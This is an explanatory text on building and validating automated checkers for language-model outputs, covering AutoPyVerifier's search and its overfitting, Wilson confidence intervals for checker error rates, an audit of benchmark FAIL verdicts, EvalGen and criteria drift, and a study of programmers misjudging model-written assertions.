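### Can labelled outputs improve a checker automatically?

AutoPyVerifier, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka introduced in April 2026, automates the revision. It starts with a task description and model outputs labelled correct or incorrect. A language model then writes up to three sets of small Python checks. By default, an output passes a set only if every check in that set accepts it.

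The system then searches for a better set. It scores each one by adding or subtracting four things:

- its F1 score on the labelled outputs
- a bonus if the search has rarely tried to revise it
- a penalty for each check it contains
- a bonus if it gives the right verdict on more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones

The system takes the set with the highest total and shows up to ten of its false acceptances and up to ten of its false rejections to a *critic*, which is another call to the same model. The critic uses the false acceptances to look for loopholes and the false rejections to look for conditions that are too strict. It also suggests which checks to add, remove or change. The model then writes up to three revised sets, and the search continues for 20 rounds. At the end, the system chooses the set with the highest F1 score and breaks ties in favor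 of the smaller set. The final sets had one to six checks.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried this with five models on mathematics, programming, function calling and instruction following. The largest gain was 55 F1 points, for GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench, a function-calling benchmark. They measured this gain on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. They also tried 27 combinations of settings and reported the best. Each search produced up to 63 sets of checks, so the reported set could be the best of about 1,700. Each benchmark supplied only 60 to 300 outputs, so some of the gain is probably luck.

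A second experiment applied the finished checks, unchanged, to another model's answers. The table shows F1 scores on ComplexFuncBench before and after the search.

| Model that wrote the checks | On the outputs used for the search | On another model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 → 62.4 | 49.7 → 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
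| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 47.9 → 84.9 | 49.7 → 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 49.7 → 49.7 |

The 55-point gain disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained nothing on LiveCodeBench, where its search hadn't helped on the original outputs either. But 16 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark improved, so the improvements from the search often carried over to a different model.

But the second experiment used the same problems, so it doesn't show whether the checks work on new ones. The best set of checks for instruction following searches for phrases from the benchmark's own instructions, such as "Create stairs by incrementally indenting each new line". It can detect that instruction whichever model answers it, but it might miss the same request in different words.

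Some of the checks would also fail tracing. One check in the best set for mathematics rejects any answer that contains the word "try" 12 or more times. No problem forbids the word, though rambling answers may often be wrong. Another check in that set compares the final answer with a field called `reference_answer`. The published instructions have a model fill in such fields from the problem and the output, without giving it the correct answer. If the field was filled this way, the check may only compare one model's answer with another's.

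The usual safeguard is to keep some labelled examples out of the search. Veritas's developers did this when they revised the instructions and tools the system uses to write checkers. They kept an edit only if it improved agreement with the official verdicts on a separate set of validation tasks, and rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. They kept only four edits over 32 rounds.

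### How many labelled candidates does an estimate need?

A developer can also use a fresh sample to estimate a checker's error rates. Suppose the sample contains 50 correct and 50 incorrect candidates, none of which were used to write or revise the checker. The checker passes 45 of the correct candidates and fails 47 of the incorrect ones. The estimated true positive rate is 90%, so the false rejection rate is 10%. The estimated true negative rate is 94%, so the false acceptance rate is 6%.

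A different sample would have given slightly different figures. The *Wilson interval* shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. If *x* is the observed share and *n* is the number of candidates, the 95% interval, with *z* = 1.96, is:

**(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

For the incorrect candidates, *x* is 0.94 and *n* is 50, which gives (0.978 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or 84% to 98%. The same calculation for the correct candidates gives 79% to 96%. So the checker may wrongly accept 2% to 16% of incorrect candidates and wrongly reject 4% to 21% of correct ones.

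Uncertainty about a checker's true negative rate, the share of incorrect candidates it rejects, matters most when few candidates are correct. If one candidate in ten is correct and the checker passes 90% of correct candidates, a PASS is right 83% of the time when the true negative rate is 98%, but only 38% of the time when it is 84%. Testing on more incorrect candidates reduces this uncertainty. With 200 of them and a measured rate of 94%, the confidence interval narrows to 90% to 97%. Even a checker that rejects all of 50 incorrect candidates could still have a false acceptance rate of about 7%.

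The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, so fifty slightly reformatted copies of one solution provide little more evidence than a single copy. The candidates should also resemble the work the checker will judge in practice, including the subtle mistakes a strong model makes.

How the developer draws the sample matters too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 attempts that official checkers had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the FAIL verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases, the checker had rejected correct work, and the rest came from broken tasks.

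The 15.3% is not a false rejection rate, which is the share of *correct* attempts that failed. Calculating that rate would also require the number of correct attempts that passed. Because the audit left out every PASS, it can't measure false acceptances either. A developer can measure both errors by labeling a random sample of all candidates before looking at the verdicts.

### Can people spot a bad check?

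People have to supply the labels, and they can also help choose the checks. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria for judging outputs and the user edits them. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, some in Python and some as questions for a neural judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

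Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses its own criteria. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems were equally accurate and caught only a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three checks instead of five. Choosing the criteria by hand helped on one task, but the checks were still far from reliable.

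Nine practitioners also tried EvalGen on a task that extracted well-known names from tweets. When asked whether the checks matched their judgements, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Their standards changed as they read more outputs, a difficulty the researchers call *criteria drift*. For example, two people first wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

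Participants also interpreted the same instruction differently. The instructions said not to extract hashtags. One participant took this to mean that "#Nike" should produce nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received a check that looked for the # character, which was right only for the second participant. More marking would not have helped the first, because every check the model had written made the same assumption. Someone has to settle what a requirement means before a developer can trace a condition to it.

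Reading the code is not a dependable safeguard. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether model-written assertions correctly described short functions from HumanEval. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

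One function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues discuss an assertion that a model wrote for it. This equivalent version uses `ret` for the function's answer:

```python
close_pairs = [(a, b) for a in numbers for b in numbers
               if a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold]
assert close_pairs or not ret
```

The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the code from comparing a number with itself, but it also skips two separate numbers that are equal. For the list [2.0, 2.0], the correct answer is True, and the assertion rejects it. The assertion also accepts any answer of False, even a wrong one. Only 18% of the participants who saw an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong.

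Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve people's accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. The assertions came from older models and the functions were short, so reviewing today's checkers could be easier or harder.

In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they had worked through an example they thought would make it fail, usually to confirm a suspicion. A developer can write such an example as a candidate and run the checker on it instead of working through it by hand.
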